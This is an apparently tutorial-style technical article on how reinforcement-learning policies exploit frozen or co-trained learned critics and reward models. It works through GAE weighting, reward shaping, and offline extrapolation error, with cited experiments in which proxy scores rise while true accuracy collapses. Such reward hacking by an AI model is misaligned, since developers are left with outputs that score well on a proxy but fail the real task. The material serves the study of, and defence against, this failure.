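# How policies exploit a frozen learned critic during reinforcement learning

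## Policies, critics and reward models, and what freezing a critic means

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model receives a number, called the reward, for its behaviour, and an update makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers have long used this method on robots and game players, and now routinely use it on language models. Many versions use a second learned model, the critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Because critics make mistakes, training a model toward whatever the critic rates highly also trains it toward some outputs that the critic overrates.

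Freezing a critic means keeping its parameters fixed while the policy continues to train. The critic's mistakes also stay fixed, so training can continue until the policy finds them. A critic that developers keep refitting still makes mistakes, but they change over time. Whether the policy finds a frozen critic's mistakes sooner than a refitted critic's depends on what the critic learns from and how "sooner" is defined.

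### One problem, token by token

A language model answering "What is 17 × 24?" writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it stops, a checking program compares the final answer with 408 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on learned substitutes for such checkers, describes this kind of reward as reliable and as one that the model being trained can't directly manipulate.

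That model is the policy, written π. The state *s* is the problem plus everything written so far, the action *a* is the next token, and the policy gives each possible token a probability. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out these correspondences in full and notes that the transitions between states are deterministic, because each new state is the old text with one more token on the end. The return *G* is the reward still to come. Here all of the reward arrives at the end and is not discounted, so the return from any point in a response is the checker's 0 or 1.

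The standard definitions are then

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s,a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

V is the average return from a state, Q is the average return once the next token is fixed, and the advantage A is Q minus V.

Suppose the response so far reads "17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4 =", and the policy gives 75 percent probability to "340" (right) and 25 percent to "320" (wrong). After "340", it reaches the correct answer, 408, in 90 percent of attempts. After "320", it reaches 408 in only 10 percent, because it sometimes corrects the error. So V = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. The advantage of "340" is +0.20 and that of "320" is −0.60, so an update based on these advantages makes "340" more likely.

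Developers train a critic to estimate these probabilities because nobody knows them exactly. The simplest method is to sample many responses, check them, and train the critic to predict the final 0 or 1 from every prefix. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as the probability of eventual success given the text so far. Another method, bootstrapping, replaces the final outcome with the critic's own prediction for a later state, which reduces noise but passes the critic's errors back to earlier states. In this setting, a critic that estimates V is enough to compare tokens, because the Q of a token is the V of the prefix with that token added.

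V is always defined for a particular policy. If training raises the probability of "340" to 95 percent and changes nothing else, the true value of the same prefix rises from 0.70 to 0.86, but a frozen critic that was exactly right at the start still outputs 0.70. *$V_0$* (2026) gives this as the reason critics normally need compute-intensive retraining in step with the policy. Besides out-of-date values, a frozen critic can have a separate fault called a blind spot, which is a region of states or responses that it rates well above their true score.

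### Critics and reward models

A reward model is a learned model that scores a finished response in place of a human or a checker. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses, with a label for the preferred one. A process reward model scores each step of a response. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a process reward model's labels record whether a step is correct, which may differ from whether the response is on its way to a right answer. In the example, a process reward model should mark "17 × 20 = 320" as wrong, while a good critic gives the same prefix 0.1 because this policy sometimes recovers. A true but useless step gets a good mark from the process reward model and a low value from the critic.

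The boundary between reward models and critics is less clear in practice. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its output at every token predicts its own final score, then uses the same network as both reward model and critic. The word "critic" also has an unrelated sense in papers such as *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), where it means a model that writes critiques for the policy to read.

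The critic traditionally supplies a baseline, a value subtracted from the return so that the policy update reflects how much better or worse the result was than expected. This makes the update less noisy. Many developers now use the average reward of several responses to the same problem as the baseline instead, and Li and colleagues list several recent reasoning systems trained without any critic. Some work is returning to critics, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a critic learn from fewer samples than methods without one.

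### Five arrangements that are easy to confuse

"The critic was frozen" can describe very different experiments. They differ in where the policy's training signal comes from and in how much information about the true score (here, whether the answer really is 408) still enters after policy training begins.

| Arrangement | What the policy's update rewards | The critic during policy training | True-score information entering |
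|---|---|---|---|
| (a) True reward, frozen critic | The checker's result, with the critic as baseline | Fixed | The outcome of every response |
| (b) Critic co-trained on a frozen reward model | The reward model's score, with the critic as baseline | Keeps changing to fit the reward model's scores | None |
| (c) Frozen critic as the signal | The critic's own output | Fixed | None |
| (d) Critic refitted on true outcomes | The critic's output, or the checker's result with the critic as baseline | Keeps changing to fit fresh, checked responses | New outcomes throughout |
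| (e) Critic refitted on one dataset | The critic's output | Keeps changing, always on the same stored data | Only the outcomes already stored |

*$V_{0.5}$* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses arrangement (a). A checker scores every response, and the baseline is a weighted mix of the average result on that problem and a frozen value model's prediction. The weight shifts toward the observed results when the two disagree by more than chance would explain. The frozen model also takes a list of the policy's recent results as input, so its predictions can follow the policy even though its parameters never change. In arrangement (a), the policy is not trained to maximize a learned score, but the critic's errors can still matter, depending on the advantage formula. For example, generalized advantage estimation can mix the critic's predictions for later states into the advantage estimate.

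Arrangement (b) is the classic recipe for training on human preferences with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Shen and colleagues list four models in it: the policy and the critic, which are trained, and the reward model and a copy of the starting policy, which are frozen. The critic is trained on the current policy's own outputs, but it learns to predict the reward model's scores and receives no ground truth about quality. If the reward model overrates long answers, a perfect critic will predict the inflated scores. The policy then exploits the reward model, and keeping the critic up to date does not correct the reward model's errors.

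Li and colleagues' setup is a clear case of (c). They first trained a critic in an ordinary run with a checker, on roughly 560,000 checked responses, and used 512 more to calibrate it. Then they froze the critic and removed the checker, so training received no new information about correctness. From that point, the critic's thresholded score was the reward and its token-by-token values were the baseline. Their comparison run, which used PPO with the checker's results as the reward and kept training the critic, belongs under (d).

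Han, Hu and Liu (2026) present a purer version of (d) in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. Their language model refines a whole response over many steps instead of writing it left to right. The policy update follows the gradient of the critic's value directly, so the checker's results affect the policy only through the critic. After each policy update, they sample new responses, check them, and refit the critic. Even this critic is partly frozen, since only its small final component changes.

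Arrangement (e) is the usual one in offline reinforcement learning, where the developer has a fixed log of someone else's actions and rewards and cannot try anything new. The critic changes constantly, as in (d), but it is not co-trained in the sense used here because it never trains on the current policy's outputs. If the policy comes to favour an action that the log lacks, refitting the critic cannot reveal that the action fails. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) calls one result "iterative error exploitation". Each round of policy improvement picks out errors in the critic, and the next fit amplifies them because it uses the same data and starts from the previous estimates.

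The cleanest comparison between frozen and co-trained critics is between (c) and (d), because both train the policy to increase the critic's output and they differ in whether the critic receives new ground-truth data.

### What counts as exploitation

The proxy score is the learned score that the policy is trained to raise. Exploitation here means a stretch of training in which the proxy score rises while the true score stalls or falls. This definition does not involve intent, and applying it requires measuring the true score separately.

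Suppose that, in the earlier arithmetic example, a frozen critic rates the prefix ending in "320" at 0.95 when its true value is 0.1, and rates "340" correctly at 0.9. A real critic would be unlikely to misjudge such a common token this badly, but the exaggeration keeps the numbers simple. Training on the critic's output favours "320". When the policy has gone from choosing "340" 75 percent of the time to an even split, the average proxy score has risen from 0.913 to 0.925, but the true success rate has dropped from 0.70 to 0.50.

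An overestimate alone does not meet the definition, because the problem comes from errors that differ between responses. A critic that rates every response 0.2 too high still ranks them correctly, and a policy trained on it can actually improve.

Han and colleagues saw the full pattern on Game24, a puzzle in which the solver must make 24 from four numbers. The policy started at about 44 percent accuracy. With the critic frozen during policy training, accuracy climbed to 49.3 percent and then collapsed to 0.5 percent, while the critic's predicted value approached certainty. When they started with the same critic but refitted it on fresh outcomes, accuracy peaked at 58.2 percent and finished at 57.5 percent. The early gain in the frozen run shows that the critic gave useful guidance at first. Exploitation begins roughly when the true score peaks and the proxy score keeps rising.

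### Three ways to measure "sooner"

Training steps are the obvious scale and the one that matters for deciding when to stop a run, but they are hard to compare between experiments. Li and colleagues make one update per batch of 1,024 responses in their main runs, but earlier made between 2 and 16 updates on batches of 256 to 1,024. One step in one setup can therefore be several in another. A higher learning rate also makes exploitation start earlier, without necessarily changing how the policy exploits the critic.

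The second scale is how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, the one from which training started. The usual measure is the KL divergence. For a trained policy P and a reference policy Q (a distribution here, unrelated to the value Q above),

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

in units called nats because the logarithm is natural. In the example the reference policy gives "340" and "320" probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. If training moves them to 0.95 and 0.05, the divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.225 − 0.080 ≈ 0.144 nats. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping P and Q gives about 0.225, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one. For whole responses the per-token divergences add up, averaged over the text that the trained policy actually writes. Developers estimate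 the total, as Lambert describes, by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

KL divergence removes much of the dependence on learning rate, but it doesn't show whether the policy has improved or worsened. Moving from 75 percent "340" to an even split also gives a KL divergence of 0.144 nats, but it lowers the success rate to 0.50, while the other shift of the same size raises it to 0.86. Changing one setting can also affect the KL and step scales differently. Lambert notes that a stronger penalty on KL divergence reduces overoptimization (continued training that raises the proxy score while the true score falls) at a given KL divergence, but may need more steps to reach that divergence.

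The third scale is the gain in proxy score before the true score starts to fall. It is convenient because the proxy is always available during training, but it is measured in the critic's own units, which need not track true success. In the example above, moving entirely to "320" raises the proxy by less than 0.04 and lowers true success by 0.60. If the critic is co-trained, its units also change with every refit. When a refit corrects an error that the policy was exploiting, the proxy score falls even if the policy has not changed.

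Which of two critics failed first can depend on whether we measure by training steps or by KL divergence. For example, a run against a frozen critic might peak in true score at step 200, after drifting 6 nats, while a run against a co-trained critic peaks at step 300, after drifting 4 nats. The frozen critic failed first by step count, but the co-trained critic failed first by KL divergence. Any claim that a policy finds a frozen critic's blind spots sooner than a co-trained critic's therefore needs to include the scale used and what the co-trained critic was learning from.

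## When a frozen critic's errors can change what the policy learns

A frozen critic can be badly wrong without giving the policy anything to exploit. It depends on how the critic's output enters the policy's update. PPO and its relatives build that update from terms of the form

$$\Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

which they average over sampled tokens. The gradient, called the score, points in the direction that makes the sampled token more likely (θ stands for the policy's parameters). The number Ψ sets the size and sign of the step. The uses of a critic below run from the least exposed to the most exposed.

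### As a baseline

In the mildest use, Ψ is the return that the response actually earned minus the critic's prediction for the text before the token, $\Psi_t = G_t - b(s_t)$. For any given prefix, the average contribution of b is

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The first step holds because a probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability, and because b(s) is the same for every token. The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. The critic therefore drops out of the expected update, however wrong it is. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general version in which b can depend on everything that came before the token.

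In the earlier arithmetic prefix, the policy gives "340" 75 percent probability and "320" 25 percent. If one parameter controls the log-odds between them, the score is 0.25 for "340" and −0.75 for "320". The baseline contributes 0.75 × 0.25 × b − 0.25 × 0.75 × b to the expected gradient, which is zero whether b is the correct 0.70 or an incorrect 1,000. The true returns contribute 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.15, so the policy still learns to prefer "340".

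What a bad baseline usually costs is noise. If the critic rates this prefix at 0.95 instead of 0.70, the variance of a one-sample update rises from 0.047 to 0.096, and training needs about twice as many samples for the same precision. (Errors don't always add noise. The quietest baseline in this example is actually 0.30, because the rarer token has the larger score.)

Reducing noise can improve the policy in practice. In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained language models with critics used only as baselines. Some of these critics also saw information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer, which is legitimate as long as that information does not depend on the current token given the prefix. The better-informed critics could help only by reducing noise, yet they produced the best policies in all four experiments. On a program-reasoning task, the critic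 without hidden information did slightly worse than a simple average over several responses.

The proof covers the expected update on fresh samples from the current policy. PPO often makes several updates on one batch, and its clipping rule cancels the update for a token whose probability has already moved far enough in the direction that Ψ favours. The baseline affects the sign of Ψ, so it also affects which tokens PPO clips. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this interaction in a small eight-step simulation in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. With 64 updates per batch, the average effect was about 0.002 with a slowly trained critic and 0.0004 with a faster one. With 16 updates, clipping never activated. Lambert notes that language-model runs often make only one update per batch, so the effect cannot occur in those runs.

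Freezing the critic before sampling prevents it from memorizing the outcomes in the batch. A critic can partly memorize these outcomes if developers refit it on the batch before computing advantages. Schulman and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the critic fits the batch perfectly, so every temporal-difference error (defined below) is zero and the policy learns nothing.

### As a shaping potential

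Reward shaping adds extra rewards along the way so that the policy gets feedback before the end. A critic is a natural source for them. The safe form pays the change in a potential Φ, a number attached to each state, so that moving from s to s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount. With a discount of 1, the total over a response of N tokens telescopes:

$$R + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\big[\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = R + \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

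Summing the shaped rewards over a response cancels every intermediate prediction. If the potential of a finished response is set to zero, the total is R − Φ(s₀), and Φ(s₀) depends only on the problem. The shaped totals therefore rank responses to a problem exactly as the true reward does. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this form preserves the optimal policy. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal under the shaped reward.

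Klassen (2016), in slides presenting that paper, describes what can go wrong with other forms. In a 1998 bicycle simulation, the agent earned a reward for riding toward the goal but received no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step has a penalty of 1 and each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. Going forward and back nets +2 − 1 = +1, so the agent gains by repeating the loop forever. With a potential, the step back also loses the 3, and the loop nets −2, the penalty for two steps.

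A developer could make the same mistake with a token-level critic by rewarding the policy with the critic's value at every token instead of the change in value. If the critic outputs 0.9 throughout, a 200-token response gets a total reward of 180 and a 100-token response gets 90, so the policy learns to write longer responses. The developer also needs to set the value of the finished response to zero. Otherwise, the critic's value for that response, Φ(s_N), does not cancel and acts as an extra reward that the policy can exploit.

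When shaping is applied properly, a poor potential affects only how fast the policy learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial Q-values and on the external rewards. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one whose initial Q-values already include the potential. For such learners, a frozen critic used as the potential serves as an initial estimate of the Q-values, which later experience can override.

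### Through bootstrapping

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the usual way to compute advantages in PPO, also adds up changes in the critic's predictions but gives later changes less weight. It starts from the temporal-difference error, which is the reward at one step plus the change in predicted value:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

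The discount is again 1, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that this is shaping with the critic as the potential, followed by an extra discount of λ per step. The extra discount prevents the cancellation.

Suppose N tokens remain, counting the current one, and the only reward, R, arrives after the last. The critic's prediction k tokens ahead appears twice in the sum, once with weight λ^(k−1) and once with weight −λ^k. With equal weights the two would cancel, but here (1 − λ)λ^(k−1) is left over. R appears once, in the last term, with weight λ^(N−1). Altogether,

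$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{N-1}R \;+\; (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,V(s_{t+k}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

The last term is an ordinary baseline and does no harm. The weights on the critic's later predictions add up to 1 − λ^(N−1). These predictions depend on the token the policy has just chosen, so they are not baselines.

For λ = 0.95, which Lambert describes as a common default for language models, and N = 100, the true reward has a weight of 0.95^99, or about 0.6 percent. The critic's later predictions have the other 99.4 percent. More than half of the total falls on the next 14 predictions alone. *VAPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning models, makes nearly the same calculation to argue that a fixed λ of 0.95 suits long responses badly. The weight of the true reward changes quickly with both λ and length:

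| λ | 10 tokens left | 100 tokens left | 1,000 tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 63% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 37% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With λ = 1, the later predictions drop out, leaving R − V(s_t), and the critic is only a baseline. Su and colleagues prove that, for a response of H tokens, the error a fixed critic adds to the expected update is at most proportional to 1 − λ^(H−1) times the critic's largest error, which is zero when λ = 1.

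These weights measure how exposed the policy is to the critic, not how much damage the critic does, since an accurate critic passes on the same information as the reward with less noise. The damage from an error depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the earlier frozen critic rates the prefix ending in "320" at 0.95 instead of 0.1 but is right about everything else. With λ = 0, the advantage depends entirely on the next prediction, so "320" gets a higher advantage than "340", which the critic correctly rates at 0.9. With λ = 0.95 and 100 tokens left, that one mistake has a weight of only 5 percent. The estimate for "320" is then about 0.14 before subtracting the baseline, still far below the estimate for "340". To reverse the order, the critic would have to keep giving 0.95 for the next 56 tokens. Bootstrapping therefore exposes the policy mainly to persistent errors, such as a critic that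 overrates a whole style of writing.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found a persistent error of this kind. They trained a language model on competition mathematics, using a rule-based checker with no evident bias toward short answers. Following common practice, they initialized the critic from a reward model and set λ to 0.95. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward model had learned to score only finished responses, and it gave low scores to early, incomplete text. The critic inherited this pattern, so its predictions tended to rise along each response and early tokens received inflated advantages.

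Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to these inflated advantages, but a bonus shared by every token at a given position would cancel, as a baseline does. A more likely explanation follows from the weights above. When a token ends the response, the actual reward replaces the critic's predictions. If those predictions are too low for unfinished responses, ending the response gets a higher advantage estimate than continuing it.

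Two changes together raised the score on the AIME, a US mathematics competition, from 5.6 to 49.0. The critic was first trained on complete outcomes from a fixed policy, and during the run its training targets used λ = 1 while the policy kept λ = 0.95. The experiment shows that critic errors can change what a policy learns even with a reliable checker. It doesn't show what freezing adds, because the critic kept training throughout, but a frozen critic with the same fault would have kept it for the whole run.

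When GAE uses λ below 1, an inaccurate critic biases the policy's update, as Schulman and colleagues showed. Yuan and colleagues also argue that any value function can go into GAE without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the term −V(s_t) and leaves the later predictions in the estimated return.

The default λ of 0.95 comes from older work on simulated robots and games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode, so even a short horizon contains real rewards. Schulman and colleagues got their best walking results with λ between 0.96 and 0.99, and found that λ = 0 gave too much bias. When a language model receives its only reward at the end of a response, a λ of 0.95 leaves the learning signal for most tokens dependent on the critic. Venkatraman and colleagues advise against low values of λ for this reason and use 1. *VAPO* instead sets λ = 1 − 1/(αl) for a response of l tokens,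 where α is a constant. This makes the true reward's weight at the first token roughly e^(−1/α) at any length. That weight is 37 percent if α is 1 but only 0.005 percent if α is 0.1, so adapting λ to length does not alone limit exposure to the critic's errors.

### As the reward or the advantage

When the critic's output replaces the checker's result, the true reward has no weight at any λ. DVPO and RFPO, two methods for training language models with a frozen critic, both make this replacement. Rewarding the policy only for changes in the critic's value doesn't protect against the critic's errors, because those changes telescope to V(s_N) − V(s₀), the critic's score for the finished response minus a constant, so the frozen critic acts as a frozen reward model.

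Such a critic is exploitable only if it ranks some options wrongly, and being out of date is not enough to cause that. If it is exactly right about the starting policy, for every prefix and every next token, then shifting probability toward tokens with positive advantage cannot lower the success rate below its starting level. This holds even after the true values have risen above the frozen ones. In the arithmetic example, the critic would still score "340" at 0.9 and "320" at 0.1. The policy might miss later improvements that the frozen values don't reflect.

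The policy also has to sample those options before the update above can reinforce them, because the update uses only sampled tokens. If one response in a million reaches a blind spot in the critic and each batch has 1,024 responses, the policy samples such a response about once every 977 batches.

The delay depends strongly on this starting probability, as a simple model shows. Suppose the policy has two options, and one parameter controls the log-odds between them. Let p be the probability of the overrated option and Δ the critic's preference for it over the other. The expected change in the log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p)Δ. While p is small, it grows at a rate of about p²Δ, so the time to reach 50 percent is about 1/(pΔ), where p is the starting value. At a learning rate of 1, this takes about 108/Δ steps from 1 percent and about 1,013/Δ from 0.1 percent. The model predicts that p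 will rise slowly for a long time and then quickly, and that some blind spots will stay undiscovered for the whole run.

Real policies can reach a critic's larger errors faster because they generalize. Suppose a critic slightly overrates long answers and greatly overrates very long ones. Reinforcing moderately long answers makes longer ones more common, so training gradually reaches the larger error even if the policy produces no very long answers at the start.

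### Through the critic's gradient

Some policies output continuous quantities, such as the forces in a robot's joints. If the action a is a differentiable function of θ and of random noise, the update can use the slope of the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s,a_\theta) = \left(\frac{\partial a_\theta}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_a Q(s,a)\Big|_{a=a_\theta}.$$

This is called a pathwise gradient, unlike the score-function update used so far. It shows how to change the action to raise the critic's output, including in directions not covered by any sample. Standard PPO for language models doesn't use this gradient because tokens are discrete and, as Lambert explains, the code treats the advantage as a fixed number so that policy updates don't pass through the critic. The flow language model of Han and colleagues, which collapsed on Game24 with a frozen critic, did use the critic's gradient.

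Suppose a policy chooses d numbers at once by adding independent Gaussian noise to a mean, and the critic's output erroneously rises with a constant gradient g. A pathwise update recovers g exactly from a single sample. A score-function update with the best constant baseline also equals g on average, but its total variance per sample is (d + 1)|g|². It therefore needs about d + 1 samples before the noise is as small as the signal, or roughly 1,000 samples for a policy with 1,000 continuous outputs.

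Pathwise training should therefore reach a smooth error in far fewer samples. The advantage is smaller when measured in KL divergence, since both methods follow the same average direction in this example and differ mainly in noise. A pathwise update follows local slopes, so it may miss an error that forms an isolated peak surrounded by flat ground. On the other hand, developers usually train critics to predict values accurately, which does not guarantee accurate slopes. These predictions come from the algebra of the two updates. Schulman and colleagues mentioned early pathwise methods in 2015 and called for a comparison with their own approach, noting that those methods had worked on problems with far fewer dimensions.

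### Why co-training on a frozen reward model does not help

In arrangement (b), the critic keeps training on new responses, but the same frozen reward model scores all of them. The arithmetic example shows how the critic learns that model's errors.

Suppose the reward model gives responses that pass through "320" an average score of 0.95, although only 10 percent are correct, and gives those that pass through "340" an accurate 0.9. A critic trained on those scores learns these averages as the values of the two prefixes. If the policy picks "340" with probability 0.75 and "320" with probability 0.25, the critic learns 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.9125 for the prefix before the choice. The advantage is then +0.0375 for "320" and −0.0125 for "340", so the update favours the wrong token. As the policy shifts toward "320", the critic refits and its value for the earlier prefix climbs toward 0.95.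 Its predictions match the reward model's scores at every stage, so a low critic loss doesn't reveal the problem.

The critic's total error has two parts:

$$V_{\text{critic}} - V_{\text{true}} = \big(V_{\text{critic}} - V_{\text{RM}}\big) + \big(V_{\text{RM}} - V_{\text{true}}\big),$$

where V_RM is the average reward-model score that the current policy would go on to earn. Co-training shrinks the first part. If the critic alone overrates some prefix, the policy's new responses receive lower scores than predicted, and the next refit corrects the critic. The second part stays, because nothing in the critic's training data contradicts it.

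A more accurate critic can even make the policy exploit the reward model sooner. With λ = 1, the expected update raises the reward model's score whatever the critic predicts, and a better critic usually just makes that update less noisy. With λ below 1, a better critic also removes bias that might have pulled the policy away from outputs the reward model scores highly. Su and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, PPO with a co-trained critic approaches a point where the expected return stops improving, up to some residual error. The return in their proof is the score from a fixed reward model, so the guarantee would hold equally if that model scored many outputs wrongly.

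An experiment that compares a frozen critic with one co-trained on a frozen reward model therefore tests only the first part of the error. If both policies end up exploiting the reward model, that gives little evidence about a critic refitted on true outcomes, as in arrangement (d), where new data can correct both parts of the error.

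## Value errors outside the training data in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning, arrangement (e) above, trains a policy on a fixed log, which might come from a hospital or from a robot that would be expensive to crash. The log's rewards are real, so the critic doesn't learn from a faulty reward model. But the critic also assigns values to actions that aren't in the log, which causes trouble because the policy can choose them.

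### How one missing action spoils other values

The log is a list of transitions, each with a state *s*, an action *a*, a reward *r* and the next state *s′*. Most offline methods fit the critic by bootstrapping. For each transition they compute the Bellman target

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

and move Q(s, a) toward y. Everything in the target comes from the log except a′, which comes from the policy in training. If the log has no example of a′ at s′, then Q(s′, a′) is whatever the network happens to output there. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

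Suppose a critic is trained on a log of human driving. At some state s′ every driver brakes, and the critic has correctly learned that braking is worth 5. Nobody in the log accelerates there, and the critic outputs 8 for accelerating, although the true value is 0. The policy now chooses to accelerate, so the target for the transition leading to s′ uses the 8. With a discount of 0.99 and no reward on that transition, the earlier action gets a value of 7.92. Its true value is 4.95 if the policy brakes at s′ and 0 if it accelerates. The log may contain that earlier action thousands of times, but every copy has the same wrong target. Further refits spread the error to earlier states. The inflated value is still 7.24 ten steps before s′ and 4.84 fifty steps before s′.

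The error can also grow with each refit, because raising the value of one action usually raises the network's output for similar actions. Suppose the value of an unseen action at s′ is always 1.05 times the value of the logged action before it. If we ignore rewards, each refit multiplies both values by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and after 100 refits they are 48 times as large. A frozen critic can't diverge like this, because its values stop changing when its training ends.

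Fujimoto and colleagues list three causes of extrapolation error. The first is absent data, as in the driving example. The second is model bias, which arises in environments with random outcomes because the few results in the log may not match the true probabilities. The third is training mismatch. Transitions that are common in the log count more in training, so the critic may be least accurate on the actions that the new policy takes most.

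A critic can mislead the policy even when its values for all logged actions are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions. One action earns a reward of 1 in the first state, and no other choice earns a reward. The best behaviour is to take that action in the first state and the other action in the second, which leads back to the first. The log contains only these two transitions. At a discount of 0.9, their correct values are 5.26 and 4.74, and the critic learns both. But this critic estimates an action's value from logged examples of the same action, and it has only one example of each. It therefore also gives the rewarding action a value of 5.26 in the second state. This is higher than 4.74, so the policy takes that action there and earns no reward.

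### Why the policy finds the overrated actions

Extrapolation error can make the critic's estimate of an action's value too low or too high. Underestimating an action does little harm if a better one is available, but overestimating it makes the policy more likely to choose it. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) makes the same point about targets, where greedy selection is more likely to spread overestimates than underestimates.

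Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0.5, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent Gaussian error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so if the policy picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 0.654, while the policy receives only 0.5.

| Number of actions | Average highest error, in standard deviations | Estimated value of the chosen action | True value |
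|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.654 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.751 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.824 | 0.5 |

Doubling the noise doubles the gap. *ADDQ* (2025), a paper on correcting this bias, notes that overestimation grows with both the variance and the number of actions. Overestimation doesn't require Gaussian noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that if the errors of *m* equally good actions average to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For the ten actions above, that minimum is only 0.033, reached when nine actions are slightly overrated and one is badly underrated.

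So far the policy has lost nothing, because all the actions were equally good. Now suppose one familiar action is worth 0.5 and the critic rates it correctly, while 100 unfamiliar actions are worth 0.3 each, with the same noise as before. About 90 percent of the time, at least one unfamiliar action will look better than the good one, and the policy's true value will then fall to 0.3.

Bootstrapping repeats the selection at every step. If each state offers ten equally good actions with fresh errors of this size, the overestimate grows toward 0.154/(1 − γ), or 15.4 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

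Double Q-learning is meant to remove this bias by using one critic to choose the action and another to evaluate it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN, the version in common use, as a partial fix. In the ten-action example, the second critic's estimate is right on average if the two critics' errors are independent, but 80 percent of the bias remains if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Two critics fitted to the same log are likely to share many of their errors, so this method removes less of the bias offline.

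### Two agents learning from the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the DDPG algorithm on simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper. DDPG trains its policy through the critic's gradient, which is the most exposed to the critic's errors of the uses described earlier. In each experiment, a new agent learned from data that another DDPG agent had collected, and acted only when the researchers evaluated it. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

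| Experiment | Source of the data | Result for the new agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All 1 million steps of another agent's training, with extra noise in its actions for variety | Worse than the agent that collected the data, with unstable values |
| Concurrent | The same data as another agent, at the same time, over 1 million steps | Worse than the other agent in every trial, with unstable or diverging values |
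| Imitation | 1 million steps from a fully trained expert | Soon left the expert's actions and failed to learn, while its values diverged |

The expert's data did not prevent value errors because it contained few examples of what happens after a bad action. Broad coverage of states and actions mattered more than the quality of the behaviour. On two toy tasks, 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour gave enough coverage for DDPG to learn successfully offline.

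The concurrent experiment is the most informative for frozen and co-trained critics. Both agents used the same algorithm and received the same transitions, but they started from different random networks and only one of them chose the actions. When the collecting agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it, and the poor result went into the data. The passive agent's critic overrated different actions. Because nobody tried them, the data could not correct those errors, even though it was new, real and plentiful. New data can correct a critic that a policy is exploiting only if it includes the actions that policy takes.

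Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games and generally found the same gap. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive critic strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training, even though the agents used Double DQN, which is designed to reduce overestimation.

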